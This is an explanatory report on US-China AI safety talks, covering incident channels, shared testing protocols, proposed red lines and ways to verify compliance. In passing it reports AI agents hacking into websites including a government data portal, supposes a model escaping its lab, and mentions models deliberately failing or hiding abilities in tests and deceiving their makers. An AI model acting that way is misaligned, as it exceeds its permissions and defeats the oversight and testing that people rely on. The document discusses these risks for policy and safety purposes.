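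It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. On 8 October, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning advised a Bloomberg reporter to ask "the competent department" about the date, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

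### Sharing incident reports

An incident channel is the easiest to start of the measures now under discussion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the best argument for it. OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers in the same way, Beijing would have no quick way to learn that the US government had not ordered it.

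Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in the same article what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end of the line. A stolen model, a hacking attack and a market crash would each need different experts. The person who answers also needs permission to speak. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two had a line.

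Governments can only tell each other about AI incidents they know of. China's rules do not clearly require a company to report a model that escapes inside the company's own laboratory, and the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen has found that companies sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing. A US official acting in good faith might call Beijing a week late because the company had only just traced the agents.

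Trust is another obstacle, since a detailed report about a vulnerability could help the other side's hackers. Supporters of a channel can cite a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might be mistaken for an attack. It did not require them to explain how their weapons worked. In an AI notice, a government could likewise state only which company the agents came from, that nobody in government sent them, and that the company is shutting them down. Technical details could follow once both sides had repaired their systems.

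China has also shown interest in a wider arrangement. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC wants countries to share vulnerability notices through multilateral bodies. According to Caiwen, he also said that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident, which he did not name. A multilateral system would reach victims in other countries but take much longer to set up than a telephone line between two governments.

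### Testing models in common

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange good testing practices is a modest step in that direction.

If the United States and China promised to let each other test their models, the United States would be giving up much more. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so the British AI Security Institute could test Kimi K3 without an agreement with Beijing. Chinese researchers cannot examine the most capable American models in the same way, because the companies do not release the weights.

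Secrecy makes it harder for rival governments to share safety tests. A good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains questions about making viruses, which a government would not want to send to a rival. A developer who had the questions could also train the model to fail them on purpose.

In a 2025 paper, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety in which rival states could cooperate without giving away dangerous abilities or secrets. They thought shared testing protocols were among the more suitable. The two governments could, for instance, agree how many attempts a tester should make, how to detect a model that is hiding its abilities, and how to report the result, while each wrote its own questions about viruses. Every laboratory would then test its own models. Both sides would know what a result meant, though Washington would still have to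 take the truth of a Chinese result on trust. China's official tests would also have to cover pathogens and self-copying, which depends on the CAC rather than the Americans.

### A shared list of forbidden uses

The two countries could agree on a short list of AI misuses to prevent if it avoided the word "terrorist". Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and have publicly renounced such weapons, so they could promise to prevent anyone from using AI to make them. Cyberattacks would be much harder to include, because each government accuses the other of hacking and neither will forbid its own intelligence services to use the best tools available.

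One way to avoid the dispute over definitions is to list what an AI system must not do, whoever uses it. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed such a list in Beijing in March 2024. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In September 2025 a larger group of scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on such "red lines" by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet done so, with a few weeks left before the deadline.

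The list would need exceptions for supervised tests. Testers at the British institute check whether models can copy themselves by asking them to do it, and a ban on all self-copying would forbid the experiments that warn people of the danger. But with such an exception, a laboratory could describe a reckless experiment as a test. Even so, a ban on releasing any model that gives an untrained person real help with a pathogen looks achievable, because no government needs such a model on the market. Governments would find it difficult to agree how much help is too much, and China would find it harder to keep supporting open weights if one of its own models crossed that threshold.

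### Verification

Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A main reason is that neither side could yet check whether the other was complying. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but their images can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or recommending films.

In 2023, the American researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check how a developer had trained a model. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a copy of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings. An inspector would then choose two saved copies and repeat the training between them. If the result did not match the later copy, the developer's record would be false. Governments would also have to track the chips so that nobody could train a second model on a hidden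 stock.

Export controls make that last step harder. A Chinese laboratory that had obtained American chips illegally would incriminate itself by declaring them. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips abroad, which gives such a laboratory more to hide. Chinese officials also distrust American hardware. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden means of tracking them or switching them off, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials would see a chip designed to report to foreign inspectors as the same kind of hardware they had complained about.

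Mauricio Baker and colleagues, writing for the RAND Corporation in 2025, are more hopeful. They describe six approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices that the two sides could examine, and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several together would catch cheating that one might miss, and a device could confirm that a developer had followed a rule without revealing the model. But they accept that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools. The approaches are also aimed at training and use on thousands of advanced chips, so they would not detect somebody who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model on a handful of machines.

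Whistleblowers need the least new technology. An engineer who knew of a secret training run could tell an inspector far more than a satellite could. In China, though, she might be prosecuted for leaking state secrets, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on what she could tell a foreigner and who would protect her afterwards.
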